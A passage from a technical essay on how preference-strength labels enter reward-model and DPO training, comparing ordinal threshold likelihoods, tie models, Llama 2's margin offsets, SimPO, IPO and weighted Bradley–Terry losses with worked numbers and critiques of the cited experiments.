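| Much better | Above 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Preferred, strength unknown | Above 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The last row is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which always pushes the gap upwards. Under the ordinal likelihood, "slightly better" is evidence against a large gap. If the model already assigns a gap of 4 to the two photosynthesis answers, this label pulls the gap down almost as hard as a label favoring the other response would. The pull stops when the gap reaches 0.5, so it never reverses the ranking.

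Annotators give the label "slightly better" to a fifth of pairs with a gap of 1.5, so a single such label does not prove that the gap is 0.5. If many annotators label a pair with a gap of 1.5 in the proportions that the model predicts, the forces from their labels cancel. The "much better" labels push the gap up with a total force of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.235. The "slightly better" labels pull it down with 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.086, and the labels that favor the other response pull it down with the remaining 0.149.

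The top category has no upper threshold, so its probability is 1 − σ(a − Δ) = σ(Δ − a), and its loss is

−log σ(Δ − a).

This is the loss with an offset, and the offset equals the threshold. For "much better" in the example, the model has to clear a gap of 2 before it predicts the label more often than not. The other categories have an offset too, along with a ceiling. A little algebra splits their loss into three terms:

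−log P = −log σ(Δ − a) − log σ(b − Δ) − log(1 − e^(a − b)).

The first term on the right is an offset loss for the lower threshold. The second is its mirror image and penalizes exceeding the upper threshold, and the third depends only on the width of the band. A developer who uses offsets of 0, 1 and 2 for the three labels is therefore using the ordinal likelihood for this example without the penalties for exceeding the upper thresholds.

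The log-likelihood is strictly concave in the gap, so any local maximum is the global maximum. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (Han, Xu and Chen, 2020) uses this property to prove that a broad class of such models has a unique best set of scores once enough comparisons connect the items. The result assumes that each item's score can vary independently, so it does not extend to a neural network, whose rewards depend on its parameters in a complicated way.

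Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines the gap, so it can show how much the extra categories add. In the example, a label with strength carries 1.3 times as much information as a plain choice when the gap is 0, twice as much at 1.5 and six times as much at 4. The advantage grows with the gap because a plain choice adds little information once nearly everyone agrees. This calculation assumes that the threshold model is correct and that the developer knows the thresholds. *When Less Is More* (2025) works with a more general class of models and argues that binary feedback can recover a ranking better than ordinal comparisons can.

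### Reward models with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues apply this approach to reward models for language. A network computes the rewards of both responses, and their difference replaces Δ. For K strengths in each direction plus a tie, the model needs 2K thresholds, which gradient descent adjusts together with the network. To keep the thresholds in order, the researchers write each one as the threshold below it plus an exponential, which is always positive. If the questionnaire has no tie option, a single threshold at 0 can replace the two innermost ones, as in the example.

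The main loss is the negative log of the ordinal likelihood, which statisticians call the ordered logit. The all-threshold loss is an alternative from large-margin learning that does not model the probability of a category. It treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the logistic losses. With the example's thresholds, "slightly better" answers five questions: the impression is above −2, above −1 and above 0, but below 1 and below 2. The all-threshold loss for this label is

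−log σ(Δ + 2) − log σ(Δ + 1) − log σ(Δ) − log σ(1 − Δ) − log σ(2 − Δ).

One judgment thus counts as five. At a gap of 1.5, the label pulls the gap down with a force of 0.71, compared with 0.44 under the ordered logit. The difference is greatest when the model strongly favors a response that the annotator judged much worse. The force then approaches 5, while under the ordered logit it can never exceed 1. The all-threshold loss is therefore more sensitive to large mistakes and to careless labels. The paper's printed index rule for this loss gives "slightly better" the same band as a tie, so an implementation should take its bands from the ordered logit.

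Afsharrad and colleagues leave out a loss that applies penalties only at the two thresholds around the chosen band, because Rennie and Srebro found in 2005 that it performed worse than the all-threshold loss. With logistic penalties, this loss consists of the first two terms in the split above. For any given thresholds, it moves the rewards exactly as the ordered logit does. The ordered logit differs only in the width term, which grows without limit as a band narrows and so stops the learned thresholds from becoming equal.

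#### Symmetric thresholds

The order in which a questionnaire lists two responses is arbitrary, so it seems natural to place the thresholds symmetrically around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the ordered logit requires this symmetry if swapping the responses only reverses the label. Symmetry also halves the number of thresholds to learn. In their tests, the symmetric version scored higher than the asymmetric one in ten of twelve comparisons.

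They also motivate the asymmetric version by suggesting that annotators may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. This is hard to apply to a scale like that of HelpSteer2-Preference, where every option is a judgment about which response is better, so an annotator who chooses "Response 1 is much better" both praises one response and criticizes the other. An asymmetry on such a scale would more plausibly come from presentation order, for example if annotators favor whichever response they read first.

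A single extra parameter can represent an order effect of this kind, whereas the fully asymmetric model adds K. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) uses one for home advantage in English football. Its model has thresholds at −γ and γ around a draw, and home advantage moves both by the same amount. Agresti suggests the same remedy for judges influenced by order.

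#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

The problem with learning the thresholds, rather than fixing them, is that training can make a label more probable by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together. For example, if a pair has a gap of 0.5 and its label's band runs from 0 to 1, the label has a probability of 0.24. Multiplying the rewards and thresholds by ten gives a gap of 5 and a band from 0 to 10, which raises the probability to 0.99, although the gap is still in the middle of the band. Because the model fixes the noise scale at 1, this scaling is equivalent to assuming that annotators' impressions are ten times less noisy.

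Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies inside its correct band, any such enlargement lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the factor grows, so no finite solution is optimal. If some pairs lie outside their bands, their loss eventually grows in proportion to the factor, which can stop the factor from growing. In one of the researchers' runs, a reward model put only about 85% of the training pairs in the right category, short of the theorem's condition. Even so, without a penalty, the thresholds in that setting kept growing throughout training, the outer ones fastest.

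The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The thresholds settled quickly at λ = 1, but at 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps between stable phases. The researchers discarded the checkpoints saved during the jumps because their rewards were unreliable.

The paper presents learned thresholds as a way to avoid choosing offsets by hand. The penalty brings back one such choice, λ, which largely determines the scale of the rewards when the network can fit nearly all the labels. The paper's claim that the penalty ensures a finite optimum is too strong, because the penalty acts only on the thresholds, while the loss for "much better" keeps falling as the reward gap grows. A network that could adjust each pair separately would still increase these gaps without limit. In the paper's runs with a penalty, however, average rewards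 stayed within a few units of zero.

### Ties and ordered categories in DPO

Developers who train with DPO often discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers kept pairs in which one response was marked "better" or "significantly better" than the other and discarded pairs with similar responses. Chen and colleagues' own versions of DPO keep the similar pairs and label them as ties. DPO-RK uses Rao and Kupper's probabilities and DPO-D uses Davidson's, both with the implicit reward gap as Δ.

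For a tie in DPO-RK, the band runs from −α to α and the force on the gap is

σ(α − Δ) − σ(α + Δ),

which pulls the gap towards zero from either side. DPO-D does the same more gently, with a force that never exceeds one half. For clear preferences, DPO-RK is DPO with an offset of α. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3, about 1.1, and ν = 1, the values at which equally good responses tie half the time.

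The experiments covered translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, the researchers trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. No annotator declared any of these ties, so the experiments show how the losses behave on pairs of similar quality, but not how well they handle human "no preference" answers.

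Ordinary DPO did worse when the tied pairs joined the training data with their nominal winners. DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well with the ties as DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. The reward gaps on unseen Chinese–English translation pairs, with β = 0.1, show the reason:

| Method | Training pairs | Gap on clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Gap on tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation |
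|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clear only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO | Clear and tied | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK | Clear and tied | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D | Clear and tied | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model strongly favored one translation or the other in most tied pairs, even though the two were about equally good. DPO-RK nearly eliminated these spurious preferences, but it also made the model somewhat less decisive on clear pairs. When the researchers used the gaps to sort unseen pairs into wins and ties by Rao and Kupper's rule, DPO-RK raised accuracy on tied pairs from 33% to 72% but lowered it on clear pairs from 87% to 75%.

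A tie is the middle category of a longer scale. Afsharrad and colleagues sketch an extension to the full scale in an appendix, without experiments. It puts the implicit reward gap into the ordered logit or the all-threshold loss and keeps the penalty on the thresholds. Strength labels would then affect training from the first step. With the example's thresholds, a "much better" pair would start with a force of 0.88 and a "slightly better" pair with 0.23, instead of 0.5 each. The thresholds would be in units of implicit reward, so their practical meaning would depend on β.

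### Ordered ratings for single responses

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered categories in another place. Its reward model reads one response at a time and gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability of a preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other:

P = Σ_s p_w(s) · Σ_(t<s) p_l(t).

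Here p_w(s) is the probability that the preferred response has rating s, and p_l(t) is the probability that the other response has rating t. Suppose the preferred response gets ratings of 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the other gets them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The preferred response then has the higher rating 52% of the time and the lower rating 15% of the time, and the ratings are equal the remaining 33% of the time.

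Each response has its own distribution, so some can be harder to judge than others, whereas Thurstone's Case V assumes equal dispersions. The method needs no strength labels, but by itself it doesn't make a slight preference produce a small difference. Its loss always falls as the preferred response moves towards the top of the scale and the other towards the bottom. To counter this, the paper adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses, which confine each distribution to part of the scale. These labels describe absolute quality, whereas the strength label "slightly better" could apply to a pair of excellent answers or a pair of terrible ones.

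### What shared thresholds assume

Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds to all annotators. Suppose a strict annotator's thresholds are actually 0, 2 and 4 and a lenient annotator's are 0, 0.5 and 1. For the same gap of 1.5, the strict annotator says "much better" 8% of the time and the lenient one 62%. If they work on different prompts, a model with shared thresholds can't separate this difference in strictness from a difference in the responses, so it will assign larger gaps to the lenient annotator's prompts. Whether real annotators differ this much would have to be measured.

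Psychometricians can relax the assumption. Cattelan describes models in which thresholds vary with a judge's characteristics or at random, and others that sort judges into groups with different thresholds. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) fits the thresholds to a single decision maker, who expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards. With any of these methods, a preference dataset would need to record who gave each label and contain enough labels from each person.

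The likelihood also treats all judgments as independent, although one annotator may supply hundreds of them. Agresti gives the example of a tasting experiment in which 53 students each compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs. The evidence that the drinks differed in appeal was fairly strong when the analysis treated the ratings as independent (p = 0.02), but weak when it allowed for each student's ratings to be related (p = 0.18).

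Treating strength as an ordered category also assumes that the categories lie on a single scale. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines define the categories partly by the kind of difference, such as formatting or correctness, so annotators who follow the guidelines classify the flaw as well as judge its size.

Finally, the thresholds need a unit. If they are fixed amounts of reward, strength labels can separate the gap from the noise scale, which binary choices cannot do. For example, if the threshold for "much better" is 2, half of all annotators would use that label for a pair with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1, while 82% would use it for a pair with a gap of 8 and a noise scale of 4, even though annotators agree equally often on which response is better in the two pairs. Several labels per pair could therefore reveal the noise scale. But if annotators use "much better" to express certainty,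 the threshold grows in proportion to the noise scale, and half of them would use the label for either pair.

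## Strength as a required gap between rewards

The loss −log σ(Δ − m) subtracts an offset m from the reward gap Δ, and the offset is larger when the labeled preference is stronger. The idea comes from structured prediction, where a model outputs a whole object, such as a word or a parse tree, and some wrong outputs are much worse than others.

### Keeping costly mistakes further away

*Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, 2003) trains a program to read handwritten words by scoring every possible word and choosing the one with the highest score. Training requires the correct word to outscore each other word by a margin proportional to the number of wrong letters, whereas an ordinary large-margin classifier would require the same margin for every word. If the image shows "house", the required margin over "hotel", which has three wrong letters, is three times the margin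 over "horse", which has one. Scores on new images are never exactly right, and this spacing makes it more likely that a scoring error leads to one wrong letter rather than three.

Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, extended the method to any measure of cost and compared two ways of using it. Write Δ for the score of the correct output minus the score of a wrong one. Margin rescaling makes the cost the required gap, and slack rescaling keeps the required gap at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the cost:

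margin rescaling: max(0, cost − Δ)

slack rescaling: cost × max(0, 1 − Δ).

With a cost of 3 and a reward gap of 2, margin rescaling gives a loss of 1 because it requires a gap of 3. Slack rescaling gives a loss of 0 because it requires a gap of only 1.

| Gap Δ | Cost 1, either method | Cost 3, margin rescaling | Cost 3, slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
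| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Margin rescaling is an earlier form of the offset, and slack rescaling is a form of weight. With both, whenever the wrong output scores at least as high as the correct one, the loss is at least as large as the penalty assigned to the mistake. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low total penalty on the training data.

The first of two drawbacks that Tsochantaridis and colleagues saw in margin rescaling is that the designer has to calibrate the costs against the scale of the scores. Under slack rescaling, doubling every cost doubles the loss, and adjusting the constant that balances the loss against the size of the model's weights can undo this. Under margin rescaling, the scores would have to double as well. A designer who gives strength labels the offsets 1, 2 and 3 faces the same problem, since 2, 4 and 6 would keep the proportions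 but train a different model.

The second drawback is that margin rescaling can train the program to avoid mistakes it would not make anyway. For example, a gap of 2 puts the correct output well ahead, but a cost of 3 still produces a loss. This matters a great deal when only the ranking counts, as in handwriting recognition. It matters less in preference optimization, where trade-offs between prompts depend on the size of the gaps, so enlarging the gap of a pair that the model already ranks correctly may still be useful.

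### The logistic version

Under margin rescaling, the loss is zero once the gap between rewards reaches the cost. *Softmax-Margin CRFs* (Gimpel and Smith, 2010) describes a similar but smooth loss that includes the cost in ordinary likelihood training. For a preference pair, this means adding the cost m to the worse response's reward before computing the probability that the better response wins. That probability becomes σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the reward gap.

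With an offset of 3, the loss is 1.31 at a gap of 2, 0.69 at a gap of 3 and 0.13 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so the offset is neither a target nor a stopping point. It moves the whole Bradley–Terry curve to the right by m. The force on the gap becomes σ(m − Δ):

| Reward gap Δ | Force with m = 0 | Force with m = 1 | Force with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
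| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

At the first step of DPO, all gaps are 0 and a pair without an offset has a force of 0.5. The force can never exceed 1, so an offset can at most double it. The effect grows as the gap widens. At a gap of 4, a pair with an offset of 3 has 15 times the force of a pair without one. An offset therefore mainly determines how long a pair keeps influencing the model.

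The older method of Taskar and colleagues finds the smallest weights that satisfy the required gaps, which penalizes large score differences. Neural reward models for language models usually lack this penalty or have only a weak version of it, such as weight decay. If the network can rank every training pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a large enough factor will satisfy any set of offsets. Suppose a "slightly better" pair and a "much better" pair both have a gap of 0.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises both gaps to 5, which exceeds offsets of 1 and 3, but the model still treats the two pairs alike. Offsets can make the gaps follow the labels only while something else, such as a short training run, keeps the rewards small.

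### The margin term in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, applied the offset to a large reward model. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It tested two sets of offsets on the helpfulness model. The table gives the percentage of held-out helpfulness pairs that each version ranked correctly. The first column lists the offsets from the strongest label to the weakest.

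| Offsets | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

With the larger offsets, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on pairs with the strongest label. The other improvements were small, and the larger offsets slightly reduced accuracy on the most similar pairs. *Llama 2* gives no error bars, but the developers held out 1,000 pairs from each of the 14 weekly batches, so 14,000 pairs is a plausible upper limit for the test set. At that size, each overall accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The differences between the three versions are more precise than this because all three ranked the same pairs, but an overall gain of half a point is still modest.

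Accuracy is also an odd test for an offset, because it measures only which response has the higher reward, while an offset affects the size of the gap between rewards. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give a trivial improvement the same gap as a vital one.

*Llama 2* reports that the offsets pushed reward scores towards the extremes until they split into two clusters, and that larger offsets did this more strongly. A reward model that sorts responses into good and bad loses some of the gradation that strength labels were supposed to add. The paper warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift and recommends work on calibrating rewards.

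A year later, Meta kept the same objective for its new reward model but removed the offset. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to diminishing improvements as the data grew, but gives no figures for the comparison.

One explanation is that a strength label substitutes for additional comparisons. With enough data, a reward model can learn from choices without strength labels how consistently annotators reject each kind of flaw, although this consistency is an imperfect measure of the size of a difference.

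Another is the filter that discarded pairs with weak labels. Under the larger offsets from Llama 2, the remaining pairs ("better" and "significantly better") would have received a 2 or a 3, so the filter had already removed much of the variation. Annotators also edited some of the preferred responses, which produced pairs that ranked the edited version above the original, but they had graded only the original choice. Meta therefore still used strength labels to filter the data. The DPO stage for Llama 3 also used the filtered pairs, with β set to 0.1, and its listed modifications don't include an offset.

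### Deriving the offset from noisy judgments

Amini and colleagues carried the offset over to DPO and gave it a probabilistic derivation. They add standard Gumbel noise to each response's implicit reward, so the perceived difference between the responses follows a logistic distribution centered on Δ. The probability that this difference is above m is

P(perceived difference > m) = 1 − σ(m − Δ) = σ(Δ − m).

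Training then maximizes this probability over the dataset. With m = 0 for every pair, the method is ordinary DPO.

The paper gives the variance of the logistic distribution as 1, but that is its scale parameter. The variance is π²/3, or about 3.3. The formula is still correct, and the error matters only when choosing an offset. The assumed noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an offset of 1 is roughly half a standard deviation rather than one.

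The derivation is sound for perceived differences, but the loss wrongly uses its result as the probability of a label. An annotator who picks "slightly better" reports that the difference is small, whereas σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the difference is at least as large as the label indicates.

These can't be the probabilities of the labels, because the probabilities of an annotator's possible answers have to add up to 1, and these can add up to more. With thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 for the three strengths and a true gap of 1.5, the probability that the annotator perceives a difference of at least "slightly better" is 0.82, of at least "better" 0.62, and of at least "much better" 0.38. These add up to 1.82, even without the labels that favor the other response.

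This misreading biases the gap upwards. Suppose many annotators label this pair in the proportions the threshold model predicts. Under the ordinal likelihood, the forces at the true gap cancel, but with offsets of 0, 1 and 2, the labels for the better response push the gap up with a total force of 0.36, while the labels for the other response pull it down with a force of 0.16. Even the "slightly better" labels push the gap up, though they should be evidence against a large one.

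It also explains why the offsets have to be set by hand. The loss falls whenever m falls, because a smaller required gap is easier to satisfy. If gradient descent could adjust the offsets, it would drive them towards minus infinity. The thresholds of an ordinal likelihood don't have this problem, since lowering one to make a label more probable takes probability away from the label next to it.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that offset losses have no underlying model of how people assign graded labels, and that developers must retune the offsets whenever the number or definition of the categories changes. The first objection is slightly too broad, because Amini and colleagues do model noisy perception, but they don't model how people answer the questionnaire. A defender could appeal to the large-margin tradition, in which the required gap is a penalty that a designer sets according to how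 serious each mistake is, rather than a claim about the probability of anyone's behavior. On that view, the offset doesn't need the derivation and should be judged by its results.

### Choosing the offset

Amini and colleagues compute the offset from scores for the two responses:

m = α · f(score of the preferred response − score of the other).

The function f is increasing, and α controls how strongly the offset applies. In their main experiments f is the natural logarithm and α is 1. Writing d for the difference between the scores, the probability inside the loss becomes

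σ(Δ − log d) = 1 / (1 + d · e^(−Δ)),

and the force on a pair at the start of training is d / (1 + d).

| Score difference d | Offset log d | Force at Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

The logarithm makes the offset negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. A negative offset doesn't require the better response to have the higher reward. With an offset of −2.3, the worse response could have a reward 2.3 higher than the better one and the pair would still exert a force of only one half. This conflicts with the paper's intuition that the better response should have a required lead. It also breaks the link to softmax-margin, which, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, allows only costs of zero or more.

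How much this matters depends on the scores. In the paper's sentiment experiment, the scores come from a classifier. A text classified as negative scores 1 minus the probability of negative sentiment, which is at most 0.5, and a text classified as positive scores 1 plus the probability of positive sentiment, which is at least 1.5. A positive text and a negative one differ by between 1 and 2 points, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.7. Two texts with the same sentiment differ by at most half a point, so their offset is always negative. The method therefore mainly reduces the influence of near-ties and barely raises the influence of clear pairs.

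In DPO, the effect of an offset also depends on β. A gap of 3 requires the odds of the preferred response to rise by a factor of about 400 when β is 0.5 and about ten trillion when β is 0.1, so offsets that worked in a reward model, such as Llama 2's 3, 2 and 1, can't be carried over to DPO without considering β.

### The experiments with offsets in DPO

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive movie reviews. The researchers fine-tuned it on reviews from the film site IMDB, generated two continuations of each review opening, and used the classifier to determine which was better and by how much. They then trained models with DPO and the offset version at 14 values of β and sampled from each model with two random seeds. They measured how positive the outputs were and how far each model had diverged from its starting point. A result lies on the Pareto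 front if no other result is both more positive and less divergent. The offset version supplied every point on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500.

For a narrower comparison, the researchers fixed β at 0.5 and added SLiC, an earlier method that requires the same gap for every pair. The table gives the average reward, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets.

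| Training pairs | SLiC | DPO | DPO with an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 (0.55) | 0.72 (0.39) | 0.76 (0.35) |
| 7,500 | 0.81 (3.56) | 0.83 (4.13) | 0.87 (3.09) |
| 10,000 | 0.85 (209) | 0.86 (32.3) | 0.89 (18.7) |

The advantage in reward over DPO is consistent, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap at any of the three sizes, although the intervals for divergence do. Amini and colleagues write that offsets help most when data are scarce, but in this table the gain in reward hardly changes, from 0.04 to 0.03, as the dataset doubles. Meanwhile, the divergence of plain DPO rose about eightyfold at the same β. The amount of training evidently affected how far the model moved much more than the choice of loss did.

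Claims about scarce data rest mostly on the second experiment, which tried to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less toxic. The researchers took 10,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, generated two continuations of each, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity at any of the six values of β, while the offset version cut it by almost half and supplied every point on the Pareto front. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well, and the offset version's share of the front fell to 57%. It is strange that 1,000 more pairs made so much difference. DPO may have been near the point where it starts to work in this set-up, in which case slightly longer training might also have closed the gap.

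Only the third experiment derived strength from human judgments. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts individually on a seven-point scale, without being asked how much better one summary was than another. The offset was the logarithm of the difference between two summaries' ratings, so a one-point difference gives an offset of 0, as in DPO, and the largest possible difference gives 1.8. The researchers trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on posts about relationships, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 100 new posts with summaries written by people.

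The offset version had the higher average win rate at all five sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), and the difference was significant at two of them. In direct comparisons it beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of cases as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% clearly differs from an even split. The paper's evidence is therefore weakest for the case closest to ordinary strength labels.

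In a further test on the movie reviews, the researchers replaced the logarithm with either the plain difference in scores, which is never negative, or the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. Both variants outperformed DPO, so a required lead seems to help by itself. But the plain difference reached a reward of 0.8 only at a divergence of about 1, while the logarithm reached it at 0.4, so the version that reduces the influence of near-ties was more efficient. Discarding the near-ties and running ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, might have achieved much the same, but the paper does not include that comparison.

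The other test varied α from 0, which is ordinary DPO, to 1. Rewards were highest at α = 1, and smaller values generally gave lower rewards and less divergence. α therefore partly moves the model along the trade-off between reward and divergence, which β already does.

### The same gap for every pair

Some objectives require a gap but ignore how strong the preference is. SLiC, in the form that Amini and colleagues tested, applies a hinge loss like that of margin rescaling to the model's log-probabilities. The log-probability of the preferred response must exceed that of the other by a constant, which they set to 1.

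SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, is a 2024 method that does without a reference model. It defines the reward of a response as β times its average log-probability per token and subtracts a constant γ from the gap:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose the preferred response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the other has −0.7. With β at 2, the gap between their rewards is 0.4. If the required gap γ is 1, the pair falls 0.6 short and its loss is 1.04. The loss is the same whether the annotator saw a trivial difference or a dangerous error.

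Identity preference optimization, or IPO, sets a constant target instead. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to prevent the infinite gaps that DPO produces when labels are unanimous. For one labeled pair, with h for the difference between the two log-ratios, its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

Since the implicit reward gap Δ is β times h, this equals (Δ − ½)²/β². The target gap is one half for every pair. Reaching it multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 148 when β is 0.1 and by 2.7 when β is 0.5. Unlike an offset, this loss also pushes the gap back down when it exceeds the target.

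The table compares these objectives with the larger offsets from Llama 2. Each uses its own units of reward, so the numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Objective | Required gap, "slightly better" | Required gap, "significantly better" | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, larger offsets | 1 | 3 | Loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | Loss stays at zero |
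| SimPO | γ | γ | Loss keeps falling |
| IPO | ½ | ½ | Loss rises |

A constant offset has a natural interpretation when annotators can declare a tie. In Rao and Kupper's tie model, an annotator declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, so a declared preference implies a minimum difference. If annotators had to choose a winner, any perceived difference would have produced one, so SimPO's γ can't be interpreted this way. It is better understood as a way of keeping pairs influential for longer.

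IPO's target could depend on the label as easily as an offset can. Replacing the ½ with m gives the loss (Δ − m)². A "slightly better" pair would then settle at a small gap and a "much better" pair at a large one. This would correct the one-sided reading of the labels, but it would treat a coarse category as an exact measurement in units of reward.

The comparison with SLiC doesn't isolate the value of letting the gap vary with strength, because SLiC also lacks a reference model and uses a different loss curve. A cleaner test would compare DPO runs whose offsets follow the strength labels with runs that use the same offsets shuffled at random among the pairs. If both did equally well, the labels would have contributed nothing. Neither Amini and colleagues nor the developers of Llama 2 ran this test.

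## Strength as a weight or a soft label

An offset puts the strength label inside the logistic function. HelpSteer2-Preference also introduced a loss that puts it outside, as a weight m equal to the annotators' score of 1, 2 or 3:

−m log σ(Δ).

Wang and colleagues call this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. It pushes the rewards of a "much better" pair apart three times as hard as those of a "slightly better" pair with the same reward gap Δ. Unlike an offset, the weight doesn't set how far apart the two rewards should be, so the designer doesn't have to convert a score into units of reward. The loss is a smooth relative of slack rescaling. It works the same way in DPO, with the implicit reward gap as Δ.

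### Counting strong pairs more than once

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight as repeated sampling. A pair with a weight of 3 adds as much to the total loss as three copies of the same pair with a weight of 1 each. Training on copies differs slightly because they usually fall in different batches, so the model makes three small updates, each starting from the gap that the last one produced, instead of one large update.

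The ratios between the weights matter more than the weights' absolute size. Doubling every weight is similar to doubling the learning rate, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used, cancel most of this effect. The ratios determine how many slight preferences it takes to match a strong one, which is three with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The labels only rank preferences by strength, so this number can't be derived from them.

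The *INF Outcome Reward Model* was trained with steeper weights, according to its model card on Hugging Face. Its developers had GPT-4o grade how much better the preferred response was in each pair of an existing dataset, then gave the three labels weights of 1, 3 and 10. If the three labels are equally common, "much better" pairs supply 71% of the total force at the start of training, compared with 50% under weights of 1, 2 and 3 and 33% without weights. NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues developed the scaled loss, was still using that loss for a reward model in 2025, according to a summary by the model host Featherless (2025).

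Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. Decision theory does offer a way, but using it requires knowing how bad each mistake is.

### The cost of an error

Charles Elkan set out the theory for ordinary classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so a doctor should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely diagnosis. Elkan proved that changing the proportions of the two classes in the training data by the right factor makes an ordinary classifier make these decisions. Weighting the examples has the same effect on the loss.

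Suppose that 60% of annotators find response B slightly better than response A, while 40% find A much better because they noticed a dangerous mistake in B. If wrongly choosing B costs 3 and wrongly choosing A costs 1, the expected cost is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A. The ordinary loss would give B a reward 0.41 higher than A's. With weights of 3 and 1, the lowest average loss is at

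Δ = log [(0.4 × 3) / (0.6 × 1)] = 0.69

in favor of A, so the minority wins. But σ(Δ) is no longer the probability that an annotator prefers A. It is 67%, although only 40% of annotators prefer A.

Elkan advised against rebalancing the data for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, because it had little effect on the resulting classifiers. He recommended training on the original data and applying the misclassification costs afterwards, when choosing an action. This is harder in preference optimization. DPO's trained model is the final product, with no later step at which a developer could apply the costs, so the loss is the natural place for them.

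All of this depends on the label measuring how bad it would be to prefer the wrong response, which the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines don't ask annotators to judge. If annotators use "much better" to mean that they are certain, they will give it to two answers that are identical except for a typo, and that pair will get the same weight as the warning about bleach and ammonia. The weight also misrepresents uncertain labels, because an annotator who is 55% sure provides almost no evidence of which response is better, yet a pair with a weight of 1 still pushes the gap upwards without limit, only more slowly.

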